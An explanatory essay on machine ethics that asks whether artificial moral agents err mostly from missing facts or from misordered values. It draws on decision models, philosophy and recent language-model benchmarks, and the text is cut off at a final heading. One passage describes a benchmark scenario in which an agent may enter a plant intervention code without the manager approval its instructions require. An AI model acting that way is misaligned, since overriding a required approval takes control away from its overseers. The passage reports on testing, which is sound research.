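# Sources of moral error in artificial moral agents: missing information or wrongly ordered values

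## Two ways a machine's moral decision can go wrong

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes decisions with moral stakes and chooses its actions partly on moral grounds. It can go wrong by lacking a relevant fact, such as whether a patient is in danger, or by weighing competing values badly even when it has every relevant fact. Which error causes more harm is a question for machine ethics. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes this field as concerned with whether machines behave acceptably toward the people who use them. The answer affects how to build such machines, because better sensors and fuller records can help with missing facts but can't correct a bad ranking of values.

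Philosophers dispute whether any machine should be called an "agent". In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 machines with some ethical theory built in and called them "ethical machines" to avoid this dispute. The definition above requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. It best fits the third of four levels on a scale by the philosopher James Moor, which Tolmeijer and colleagues describe. The first level covers machines that merely have ethical effects, such as an assembly-line robot that displaces a worker. The second covers machines with safety built into their design, such as an autopilot. Explicit ethical agents, the third level, draw on ethical knowledge when they decide. Full ethical agents, the fourth, can also justify their judgements, and humans are the only examples so far.

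### From explicit rules to language models

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents MedEthEx, an older machine of the explicit kind, though it only gives advice. It handles one type of dilemma: a competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker answers questions about the case, and the program uses the answers to score each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. A rule then compares the scores. A learning program produced this rule from four cases on which ethicists agree, and the rule also covered the other 14 cases possible in this dilemma. Under the rule, MedEthEx recommends trying again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or forfeit a large benefit.

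A program of this design can fail because it receives wrong information or because it has learned a wrong rule, and anyone can see which of the two happened. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. If he refuses out of long-standing religious conviction, the ethicists would accept his decision, and the program gives the same answer. If he refuses because he has heard a false rumour about the drug, his decision is not fully autonomous and the rule recommends trying again to persuade him. A health worker who mistakes the rumour for a religious conviction, and answers the program's questions accordingly, will get wrong advice even though the rule is good. If the program had learned a bad rule, such as accepting every refusal, its advice about a patient who believed the rumour would be wrong however carefully the worker answered.

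Most current systems offer no such rule to inspect. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and they turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that some of its output sends an email, moves money or shuts a valve. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, had nine such models monitor a simulated industrial plant, among other tasks. In the simulation, a leak is developing, and circumstantial evidence indicates that waiting will let harmful chemicals escape. An engineer asks the model to enter the intervention code, but its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, pending legal review. The model can either enter the code with a single tool call or wait.

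Nobody specified how to weigh obedience against preventing a spill, so any ordering of the two that a model applies comes from its training. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this feature. It places 12 models in the role of android characters in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, gives them no moral rules, and lets each choose according to its learned preferences.

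### Information errors and priority errors

An agent's *value ordering* is how much weight it gives each value, or which value it puts first, when values conflict. An *information error* is a wrong decision that the agent would have made correctly with the same value ordering if it had known the relevant non-moral facts. A *priority error* is a wrong decision that the agent would still make if it knew those facts, but that a better value ordering would correct. Both definitions depend on what the agent would have done if only its information or only its value ordering had been different, so the wrong act alone cannot show which kind of error it was.

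A fact can be missing from a machine's moral decision in different ways. For example, an elderly client refuses her evening medicine. Her home-care assistant is a language-model agent with access to her records and a telephone line. A hospital doctor changed her prescription last week, and missing a dose is now probably dangerous. This fact may have been *unavailable* because the hospital never sent its letter and no query the assistant could make would have revealed the change. The assistant may have *overlooked* it, processing the letter along with a delivery receipt and a physiotherapy timetable without recognising that the letter mattered. Or the assistant may have *never sought* it, even though the prescription on file was visibly out of date and one call to the pharmacy would have revealed the change.

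Overlooking a fact is a failure of moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Failing to seek a missing fact is a failure of gap recognition, the ability to notice that a fact needed for a sound judgement is absent and go after it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate abilities and lists them with three others: weighting the features, assigning moral reasons to them, and combining them into a coherent judgement. An agent may have none of these failings if the fact was unavailable to it. It still made an information error, but the hospital would need to look for the remedy in its post room rather than in the agent.

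Information errors are harder to separate from priority errors than the definitions suggest. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, converting them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. The conversion step involves both facts and values, so a failure there can be hard to classify. The assistant might register that the prescription changed but not treat the change as a reason to act. If adding the sentence "a missed dose could now kill her" would alter its decision, it lacked a further fact about consequences; otherwise, the error is in how it ranks her life against her refusal.

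Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, make nearly the same distinction in different terms. They divide an artificial agent's reasoning into a part that handles what it ought to do and a part that holds its facts and beliefs, roughly as older expert systems paired an inference engine with a knowledge base. *Instrumental mistakes* arise in the second part, from false beliefs, a lack of common sense, or a poor grasp of an action's consequences. *Mistakes of intention* concern goals and limits. Their leading example of a wrong goal is Nick Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only aim is to enlarge its paperclip collection and which might steal paperclips or make them out of its owners' atoms. Their example of a wrong limit is a machine that stays within the permitted quantity of material but uses the wrong material, as when a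 household robot cooks the cat.

Instrumental mistakes correspond closely to information errors. Mistakes of intention are a broader category than priority errors, because the paperclip maximiser does not exactly rank human life too low; nobody included human life among its values. This can be described as a weight of zero, which fits the definition of a priority error, but the fault was an omission in the specification, not a considered ranking. Badea and Artus also argue more broadly that no rule can determine its own interpretation, so they expect mistakes of intention to remain under any list of rules. They suggest writing the relevant facts into the agent by hand, so that any remaining mistakes must be mistakes of intention.

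### A simple decision model

A little arithmetic makes the distinction exact. Suppose an agent gives each available act *a* a score, and chooses the act with the highest:

score(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × Σᵥ *w*ᵥ × *u*ᵥ(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and P(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to each. The term *u*ᵥ(*a*, *s*) measures how well act *a* serves value *v* in state *s*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵥ is the weight of that value. The weights sum to 1. For each state, the formula adds up the weighted scores and multiplies the total by the state's probability, then sums the results over all states. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about the facts, and the weights represent its priorities.

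Jeremy, an early program that Anderson and colleagues named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, scored acts by their expected pleasure and displeasure. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an act would bring each person (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two figures for each person and added up the results. Because Jeremy had only one value, it could not put its values in the wrong order. But as Anderson and colleagues note, most ethicists would object that pleasure is not the only thing that counts, since a sum of pleasures can favour violating one person's rights.

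The home-care assistant must choose between two acts by weighing autonomy and wellbeing. Respecting the refusal scores 1 for autonomy, and for wellbeing it scores 1 if the missed dose is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous. Calling a nurse scores 0 for autonomy and 1 for wellbeing in either case. Suppose the correct weights are 0.3 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, and the correct probability of danger is 0.9, which is what a person who had the hospital's letter would assign. Respecting the refusal then scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 and calling the nurse scores 0.70, so the assistant should call the nurse.

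| Assistant | Probability of danger | Weight of autonomy | Weight of wellbeing | Respect the refusal | Call a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and weights correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 | **0.70** |
| Information error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | **0.93** | 0.70 |
| Priority error | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.64** | 0.40 |

An assistant that estimates the danger at 0.1 respects the refusal, and so does one that correctly estimates it at 0.9 but gives autonomy a weight of 0.6. A relative who came home to find the dose untaken could not tell which of these errors the assistant had made.

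Better information would change only the misinformed assistant's decision. In this example, an assistant respects the refusal whenever its weight for autonomy exceeds its weight for wellbeing times its estimate of the probability of danger. The misinformed assistant has the correct weights, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, so it will call the nurse once it learns enough to raise its estimate above 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The assistant with the wrong weights gives autonomy more weight than wellbeing, so it would respect the refusal even if it were certain of the danger.

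The model includes the probability of 0.1, but not whether the letter was unavailable, overlooked or never sought. It also starts at the moment of choice, so it cannot show that phoning the pharmacy first would have been wiser. Showing that requires calculating the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to choose if it learns a fact before acting. An error in this sense also differs from a bad outcome. Even on the correct figures, one missed dose in ten does no harm, so an assistant that wrongly respected the refusal would sometimes cause no harm.

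Adding up weighted values is also a simplification, and Anderson and colleagues rejected it for MedEthEx because it cannot express how duties relate to one another. Two of their training cases support this. In the religious patient's case, accepting the refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, but 4 points lower on both avoiding harm and doing good. The right answer is to accept, so three times the autonomy weight must exceed four times the other two weights combined. In the other case, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would prolong his life. Trying again scores 2 points higher than accepting on both avoiding harm and doing good, but 2 points lower on autonomy. The right answer is to try again, so the other two weights combined must exceed the autonomy weight. No set of positive weights satisfies both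 conditions. The learned rule gets both cases right by treating full autonomy as a threshold. Once a refusal reaches it, harm and benefit no longer count. A value ordering can therefore include rules about which value wins, as well as weights.

Nobody can look up a language model's value weights, so researchers have to infer how it orders its values from its choices. A common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, which turns many pairwise comparisons into a single scale. Researchers give the language model conflicts between two values at a time, record which value each choice favours, and fit one number to every value so that the gap between two numbers gives the odds that one beats the other. The scale is in log-odds, so a gap of *d* means a winning probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal values each win half the time, a gap of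 0.4 means winning about 60% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means winning about 88%. Gaps add, so if privacy stands 0.4 above loyalty and loyalty 0.4 above courtesy, privacy should beat courtesy about 69% of the time. The scale reflects how often a value won in the particular cases tested, whatever was at stake in them, so winning 60% of comparisons does not mean having a weight of 0.6 in the decision model. A single scale also cannot represent a cycle in which privacy beats loyalty, loyalty beats courtesy and courtesy beats privacy.

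### What makes a decision an error

The home-care example came with its correct weights attached. Real decisions do not, and to call one of them an error takes a standard from somewhere. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 of them, or 75%, compare the model's answers with some reference, which may be the judgements of a crowd or of experts. Consistency across similar or repeated questions figures in 28 papers. Only 10 ask whether a verdict falls within a range of reasonable ones. (Some papers use more than one standard.)

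Agreement with ordinary people is the easiest standard to apply, and it works best where people agree with each other. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), language models matched human judgements of real-life dilemmas when consensus was high. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the spread of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. It is hard to say what a wrong verdict would be on such a dilemma, because scoring against the majority would also count a large minority of people as wrong.

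MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, goes beyond expert verdicts by including professional philosophers' criteria for what a good analysis of each case should contain. Even leading models have scored poorly against these criteria, but Zhu and Lazar argue that much of the shortfall comes from the criteria. They had 11 models write criteria for the same dilemmas. In the 100 cases that looked most favourable to the philosophers, they counted 5,748 instances of considerations that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those criteria to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, though their answers had not changed. Some rise was to be expected, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy, and a longer list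 of considerations does not amount to better judgement. Still, the size of the rise suggests that much of the models' apparent moral error came from how the criteria were written.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a verdict is reasonable, arguing that many moral questions have more than one defensible answer. In the home-care example, with the probability of danger at 0.9, any autonomy weight below about 0.47 leads to calling the nurse. A critic who accepts every weight from 0.2 to 0.4 will therefore condemn the same act as one who insists on exactly 0.3. If the reasonable range extends to 0.6, respecting the refusal becomes permissible and the priority error disappears. The case against the assistant that put the danger at 0.1 disappears too, since it performed the same permissible act, so judging verdicts alone will miss its important mistake about the danger.

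The remaining standard is that an agent should treat two descriptions of a situation alike if they differ in nothing morally relevant. Applying it requires no view about the right answer. Libert and colleagues rewrote each of their three scenarios in five ways, keeping every number and every relevant feature the same, and sampled each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. They also tested for other structural faults, such as a verdict that switches back and forth as the stakes steadily rise. A model can pass with either of two opposite policies. In a scenario about a financial firm's data practices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details to the customer nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld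 them in 85–90% of trials, in line with the preference stated in its instructions. They scored 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1, respectively.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. The assistant that weights autonomy at 0.6, for example, would respect the refusal however the case was worded. An unstable verdict shows that something is wrong, but not whether the new wording changed which facts the model picked out or how it weighed them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) narrows this down by checking, before the verdict, whether the model identifies the same morally relevant features when irrelevant details change.

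Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Li and colleagues found that 75% of their models behaved significantly differently in a full game scene with images than in a bare text version of the same dilemma, but the full scene may contain morally relevant facts. In a related test, GPT-4.1 put human interests first in every trial when it could sacrifice an android to save a human, but in only 5.1% of trials when it had to kill an android to get information vital to human safety. Most of the models showed this pattern, which Li and colleagues call an inconsistency. The choices may be consistent, however, if killing a bystander for information differs morally from choosing whom to save.

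## The case that missing information is the main source

The view that missing information causes most moral error rests on an older argument about people. Two people who disagree about the death penalty, for instance, may both want fewer murders and differ only over whether executions deter them. If most moral disputes are like this one, then most wrong verdicts come from factual mistakes, and an agent with ordinary values and enough facts would seldom make serious moral errors.

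### Beliefs, attitudes and the ideal observer

This argument uses terms from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944), though Stevenson did not accept its conclusion. He held that two people disagree *in belief* when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants to settle the matter. They disagree *in attitude* when no outcome could satisfy them both and at least one of them wants to make their preferences match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two medical researchers. If both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would work, a trial could settle the dispute. A trial would not help if they agree about what two treatments would do but disagree about which of two diseases should get the limited funding.

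Most real disputes mix disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude. When a union asks for higher wages and a company refuses, they want different things and may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and whether the company could pay and still make a profit. Facts can help because beliefs influence attitudes. For example, employees who learn how much their chief executive earns may start to disapprove of her. But Stevenson thought disagreement in attitude distinguishes moral disputes from other disputes. According to an Oxford University Press summary of his argument, attitudes determine which facts are relevant to a dispute and whether it is over, so the parties can agree on every fact and still be in dispute.

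Roderick Firth gave information a larger role in 1952. He proposed, roughly, that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) list the observer's six characteristics in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine and use all those facts at once, has no stake in the outcome, feels no distorting emotion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because he was trying to define morality and could not assume it. For the same reason, he could not limit the observer's knowledge to the morally relevant facts, so the observer has to know all the non-ethical ones.

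On this account, normal people's values are already good enough for them to judge well. They need only more facts, a firmer grasp of them, and freedom from bias and passion. But bias and passion have little to do with missing information, since a judge who favours his nephew may know everything about the case. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, adds that nobody can find out what an ideal observer would think. If rightness depends on consequences, the observer would need to know an act's effects until the heat death of the universe.

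### The realists' argument

Moral realists believe that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks, and that ordinary reasoning can often discover which. They therefore have to explain why people have not converged on the truth, and according to Smyth nearly every prominent realist who has written on the problem appeals to ignorance of non-moral facts. Smyth quotes David Brink (1989) as saying that many genuine moral disagreements depend on such facts, and Russ Shafer-Landau (2003) as saying that consensus on them, along with better reasoning about means, would remove a great deal of disagreement. Boyd went furthest in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), where he claimed that agreement on non-moral issues would end almost all disagreement about the moral issues of ordinary life. Missing information would be the main source of error only if a claim about as strong as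 Boyd's were true.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most people share broad values, such as a concern for human life and wellbeing.
2. When their moral verdicts differ, the usual reason is that their factual beliefs differ.
3. So better information would remove most moral disagreement, and with it most moral error.

Aristotle's defence of slavery is a common example of a moral error attributed to a factual one. Ralph Wedgwood, whom Smyth also quotes, traces it to the false belief that non-Greeks were so intellectually inferior to Greeks that slavery was in their own interest. Without that belief, the argument goes, Aristotle would have agreed with modern readers about slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) raises the possibility that some disagreements are only apparent. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it because their conditions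 differ, while both follow the same more basic principle.

Boyd also suggested why differences in values might matter so little. He thought that goodness consists of a cluster of human goods that tend to sustain one another, so that in real life they mostly occur together. Ethical theories that weight these goods differently will then still agree about nearly all actual cases. In the home-care model, if one of the two acts served both autonomy and wellbeing better, it would score higher under any positive weights, and even an assistant with poor weights would choose it. This is a powerful part of the case because it predicts few bad decisions even if many agents have badly ordered values. But it doesn't apply when the goods conflict, and MedEthEx was designed for such conflicts, in which a patient's refusal of treatment sets autonomy against benefit.

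Boyd conceded that agreement is hard to reach on a few real cases and on many that philosophers invent, and he suggested that these may have no determinate answer. He also counted theological questions as non-moral. If two people disagree about divorce because only one of them believes that God forbids it, their dispute is factual in his sense, but no sensor or database could settle it.

Even if both premises about disagreement are true, the conclusion about error doesn't follow, because people who agree may all be wrong. Support for slavery was close to universal across cultures before 1700, as Smyth points out, so for most of history this widespread error came with little disagreement to explain. The realist has to show that shared errors also come from missing facts, as Wedgwood tries to do for Aristotle.

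Sauer (2019) supports the first premise in *The Argument from Agreement*, although he is arguing against moral realism. He holds that people disagree rather little about morality, and argues that they would disagree more if moral facts existed independently of human minds.

### Whether factual beliefs explain moral verdicts

Smyth mainly disputes the second premise. He argues that people often form a moral view from emotion or intuition and find factual reasons for it afterwards. Someone who says that cockroaches deserve extermination because they spread disease is probably expressing disgust, and would keep the view after learning that they spread none. Likewise, most supporters of the death penalty would still think that the worst murderers deserve to die even if they came to believe that executions deterred nobody. Smyth allows that people might change their minds if they believed that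 one execution would prevent all future violent crime. So attitudes to the death penalty do respond to facts, but the effects actually in dispute may be too small to change them.

Smyth uses a calculation to illustrate how many moral disagreements better information could resolve. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgements. Smyth assumes that it produces 75%, which he considers conservative, and that factual beliefs produce the rest. For any two opposed judgements, the chance that intuition produced both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that factual beliefs produced both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. In the remaining 38% or so, factual beliefs produced only one of the two, and correcting them might or might not end the dispute. Better information could therefore resolve between 6% and 44% of disagreements. The result is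 sensitive to the assumed 75%. If intuition produced only half of all judgements, the range would run from 25% to 75%.

Some beliefs that look factual also turn out to be moral. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He called Jews inhuman because they denied that Christ was the son of God, and he was right that they denied it. His moral mistake doesn't seem to rest on a mistake about biology, since he was addressing Jews directly and can hardly have thought that they lacked human intelligence. Smyth concludes that the disagreement with Peter is moral. Boyd could answer that he uses "non-moral" broadly enough to cover the question of Christ's divinity. Still, many people have shared Peter's theology without thinking unbelievers less than human.

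### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

Richard Brandt tested the premise of shared values by doing fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people, and published the results in 1954. He found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he could not trace to any difference in non-moral belief. For example, Hopi adults tolerated rough play with captured birds, which seldom lived long, though they did not believe that birds were insensitive to pain. Michele Moody-Adams later criticised the study. A conclusion like Brandt's is also hard to establish because a researcher can rule out only the factual beliefs that he thinks to ask about.

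In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into why certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North. Nisbett and Cohen attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South descended from herders, in Scotland for example, and a herder known for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. Doris and Plakias tentatively argue that neither ignorance of the facts nor any other obvious distortion plausibly explains the North–South difference, so it may well persist even among people in ideal conditions for judging.

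Realists have several replies. Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, argues that genuine moral disputes can in principle be resolved by coherentist reasoning, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until these fit with one another and with their other beliefs. Few Southerners or Northerners have examined their views about honour in this way, so Nisbett and Cohen's evidence cannot show that the difference would survive such reasoning. Other realists point to self-interest, prejudice or a lack of imagination as sources of disagreement.

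Any of these replies might rescue moral realism, but they give little support to the claim that moral error comes mainly from missing information. Suppose a man who thinks an insult justifies a beating changes his mind after reflecting on his principles, without learning any new fact about insults or beatings. He has corrected how much weight he gives to honour. A realist who relies more on reflection to explain away disagreement is therefore attributing more moral error to values.

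### An advisor that supplies the facts

An argument about human disagreement does not by itself show how often machines err because of missing information and how often because of bad priorities. Boyd thinks human evolution and psychology explain why people can recognise one another's basic needs. A language model gets its value ordering from training, which may not reproduce the values most people share. Models can also disagree when they have the same facts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did over telling a customer about a firm's data practices. However, machines may be more prone than people to errors from missing information, because a model with vast general knowledge can have no information about a particular patient beyond her file.

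Giubilini and Savulescu nevertheless propose an *artificial moral advisor* that fits the argument closely, because it would gather the facts and leave the values to its user. They begin with a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of or whether anyone recycles the waste from the nearest bin, so she will often get it wrong by her own standards. In their more serious example, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. People react more strongly to rare, large losses of life than to frequent, small ones, and so fail to apply their own principles about liberty consistently.

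The advisor would work much like a restaurant-finding app. It would take in information from its surroundings, model that information according to the user's criteria, carry out the task and report the result. A user who cares about animals could ask for restaurants that avoid meat from intensive farms. If she could not state her principles, the advisor would ask what she thought was right in various situations and derive rules from her answers. It could also rank the options by how well each met her standards.

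In the decision model, the user provides the weights and the advisor provides the probabilities. Because the design takes the user's values as given, any advice that is wrong by her own standards must come from bad information or faulty processing. But this hides errors in her priorities without removing them. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the advisor would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so they would add "moral filters" against advice to kill or steal, with experts to help choose them. These filters correct values without adding facts. The two also hope that facts will improve values indirectly. A committed utilitarian whose advisor tells him to give half his income to charity might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

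Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that most people have no stable set of values to enter. What people care about shifts with the situation, the wording of the question and recent events, and they partly construct their values as they need them. Values also often conflict. For example, a filter against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu expect that filters will rarely need exceptions, but Liu and colleagues doubt this.

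Their other main objection is that people might not use the facts well. A large body of research finds that people accept information that fits their worldview and attack information that does not, and that more education or general knowledge does not lessen this tendency. Users might follow the advisor when it agreed with them and ignore it otherwise. An advisor that learned from their reactions could start telling them what they wanted to hear. This is a serious problem for a machine that advises people, but less so for an agent that acts on its own and need not persuade anyone. The lack of a stable value ordering affects both, because someone still has to decide how either should weigh values against each other.

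Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrow advisor for doctors, who have large stores of patient data and a widely accepted framework of four principles: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. But the precedent is discouraging. Giubilini and Savulescu had cited IBM's Watson, which recommended medical treatments, as a sign of what such software could do. IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson had learned from limited data and gave some unsafe and incorrect advice about cancer, which suggests information errors. However, it also ranked treatments solely by how long they would keep a patient free of disease, and more data would not have made it consider what else the patient valued. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take kidney allocation as their test case in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), and likewise treat ignorance as one common source of moral error, alongside confusion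 and bias.

### Dilemmas that disappear on further search

Some apparent conflicts of values exist only because the agent has not found a better option. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) defines a *moral quasi-dilemma* as a situation in which every action the agent immediately knows of violates some moral requirement. An action that satisfies all the requirements may or may not exist. In the paper's version of the trolley problem, the agent is in the cockpit of a train that has lost its brakes and is about to kill five workers. The agent has about ten seconds to decide whether to use a switch that would send the train onto another track, where it would kill one person. But the cockpit may be full of buttons and levers that the agent has not tried, and one of them could be a hidden emergency brake.

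This example favours the information view more than the death penalty does, because learning the missing fact removes the need to rank the values. An agent that would divert the train and an agent that refuses to kill anyone by its own action disagree about the switch, but both would pull the brake. Similarly, if the home-care assistant asked the client why she was refusing her medicine, it might learn that she could not swallow the tablets, and a liquid version would then serve both her autonomy and her health. Researchers can test whether a model detects that such a fact is missing, and can train it to request it.

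Kasenberg and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may not know the way out. It may lack a fact about the world, such as where the brake is, or it may have too many possible plans to consider them all. In the second case, the agent could have every fact it needs and still not find the way out, so it would need more time to think or better search methods. Both problems can occur together. The paper describes a military drone that has found a terrorist who will soon kill 12 people, but cannot fire without also hitting four civilians. The drone might be able to draw him away from them, but to find out, it would have to consider many possible flight paths, and it might learn how he would react only by trying.

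Searching has its own risks. Suppose the agent on the train counts only deaths, and a quick search has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a brake. Throwing the switch at once kills one person. Searching first, and throwing the switch if nothing turns up, causes 0.9 deaths on average if the agent always reaches the switch in time. If it misses the junction, five people die. Searching first is worse if an unsuccessful search has more than about a 3% chance of making the agent too late. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore want agents to be able to stop searching while they can still act. They also note that some physical experiments are safer than others. Shouting and waving at the workers is unlikely to hurt anyone, while pulling an unknown lever might make matters worse.

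An agent can show that a quasi-dilemma has a solution by finding one, but to show that it has none, the agent would have to check every possible plan, which is seldom feasible. It will often run out of time before it knows whether a solution exists. It must then choose the least bad option it has found, and it needs a value ordering to do that.

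## The case that wrongly ordered values are the main source

An agent that has to settle for the least bad option may have every fact it needs and still rank its values badly. On the rival view, this fault causes most moral errors, or soon will. No one philosopher makes the whole case, but four of them supply its premises:

1. Facts alone do not settle what to do.
2. Several values bear on most hard choices, and none of them always wins.
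3. How much an agent knows and what it aims at can vary independently.
4. So as artificial agents come to know more, bad ordering will account for a growing share of the errors they still make.

Someone can accept all of this and also think that missing information causes most errors today.

### Facts and verdicts

The first premise goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what people *ought* to do without explaining how the second follows from the first. In the home-care example, "call a nurse" does not follow from "a missed dose will probably harm her" until someone adds that preventing the harm matters more than respecting her refusal. Philosophers call the principle that no "is" entails an "ought"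 Hume's Law, but Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning* that they disagree about what the passage means.

Hume also came close to the distinction between information errors and priority errors when he contrasted a mistake of fact with a mistake of right in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. He compared two killings. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, and knowing it might have stopped him. Nero knew all the relevant facts when he killed Agrippina, including that she was his mother, but revenge, fear or self-interest outweighed duty and humanity. Hume thought people should suspend judgement about a killing until they know, for instance, whether the dead man was the aggressor. Once they know every circumstance, he wrote, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and their approval or blame comes from feeling.

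The premise does not depend on this theory of feeling. A philosopher who thinks that reason discovers moral principles can agree that non-moral facts yield no verdict without them. But the premise shows only that every decision needs some ordering of values, not that orderings are often wrong. Hume believed that people have a feeling for the happiness of mankind, and that reason plays a large part in moral decisions because the effects of an action are often hard to work out. People who shared that feeling and gave it enough weight would go wrong mainly by misjudging effects, as the information view predicts. Some desires also rest on factual mistakes. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume describes a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

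In the same chapter, Hume gives a more alarming example. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with this preference need not be mistaken about the world or the finger, so correcting their factual beliefs would not change it.

### Duties and values in conflict

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several basic duties and that none always comes first. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he called these *prima facie duties*. An act is a prima facie duty if a feature of it, such as keeping a promise, would make it a duty if nothing else morally important counted against it. His list also includes making up for past wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. He would miss a trivial appointment with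 a friend to prevent a serious accident, but he would not break a promise just because doing so produced slightly more good.

Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing, and that all the other effects are equally good. A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most good, so they have to break the promise. Ross thinks that most people would keep it, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

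The utilitarian can reply that the disagreement is still about facts. Broken promises weaken trust, so keeping the promise produces 1,000 + *x* units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. After subtracting the damage to trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping it. The utilitarian must then break the promise however small *z* is, but Ross still denies that such a small gain releases anyone from a promise. He and the utilitarian could therefore agree about every consequence, including the effects on trust, and choose differently. Ross adds that even someone who knew all of an act's good and bad effects would have no principle for deducing whether the act is right overall. He compares this to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others.

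The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the idea that all good things must in the end be compatible. Boyd's claim that human goods tend to sustain one another is similar but milder. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin argues that rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy and that total liberty for the powerful deprives the weak of a decent life. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he also denies that people can grade all values on one scale and make moral decisions with a slide rule. If he is right, the weights in the decision model are at best a rough description of how an agent chooses. He thought that even wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas could not always reach clear-cut answers, so Firth's ideal observers might know everything and still disagree.

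The second premise, that values conflict in most hard choices, is plausible because conflict often makes a choice hard. Ross went further and suggested that probably every act that does good to one person harms another. But in most such conflicts, one side matters so much more that any sensible ordering would lead to the same decision. A home-care assistant that reorders tablets or reports a fall is far more likely to get a fact wrong than to weigh privacy too heavily. The second premise therefore gives little indication of how many of a machine's decisions depend on how it orders its values.

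### Whether knowledge brings better goals

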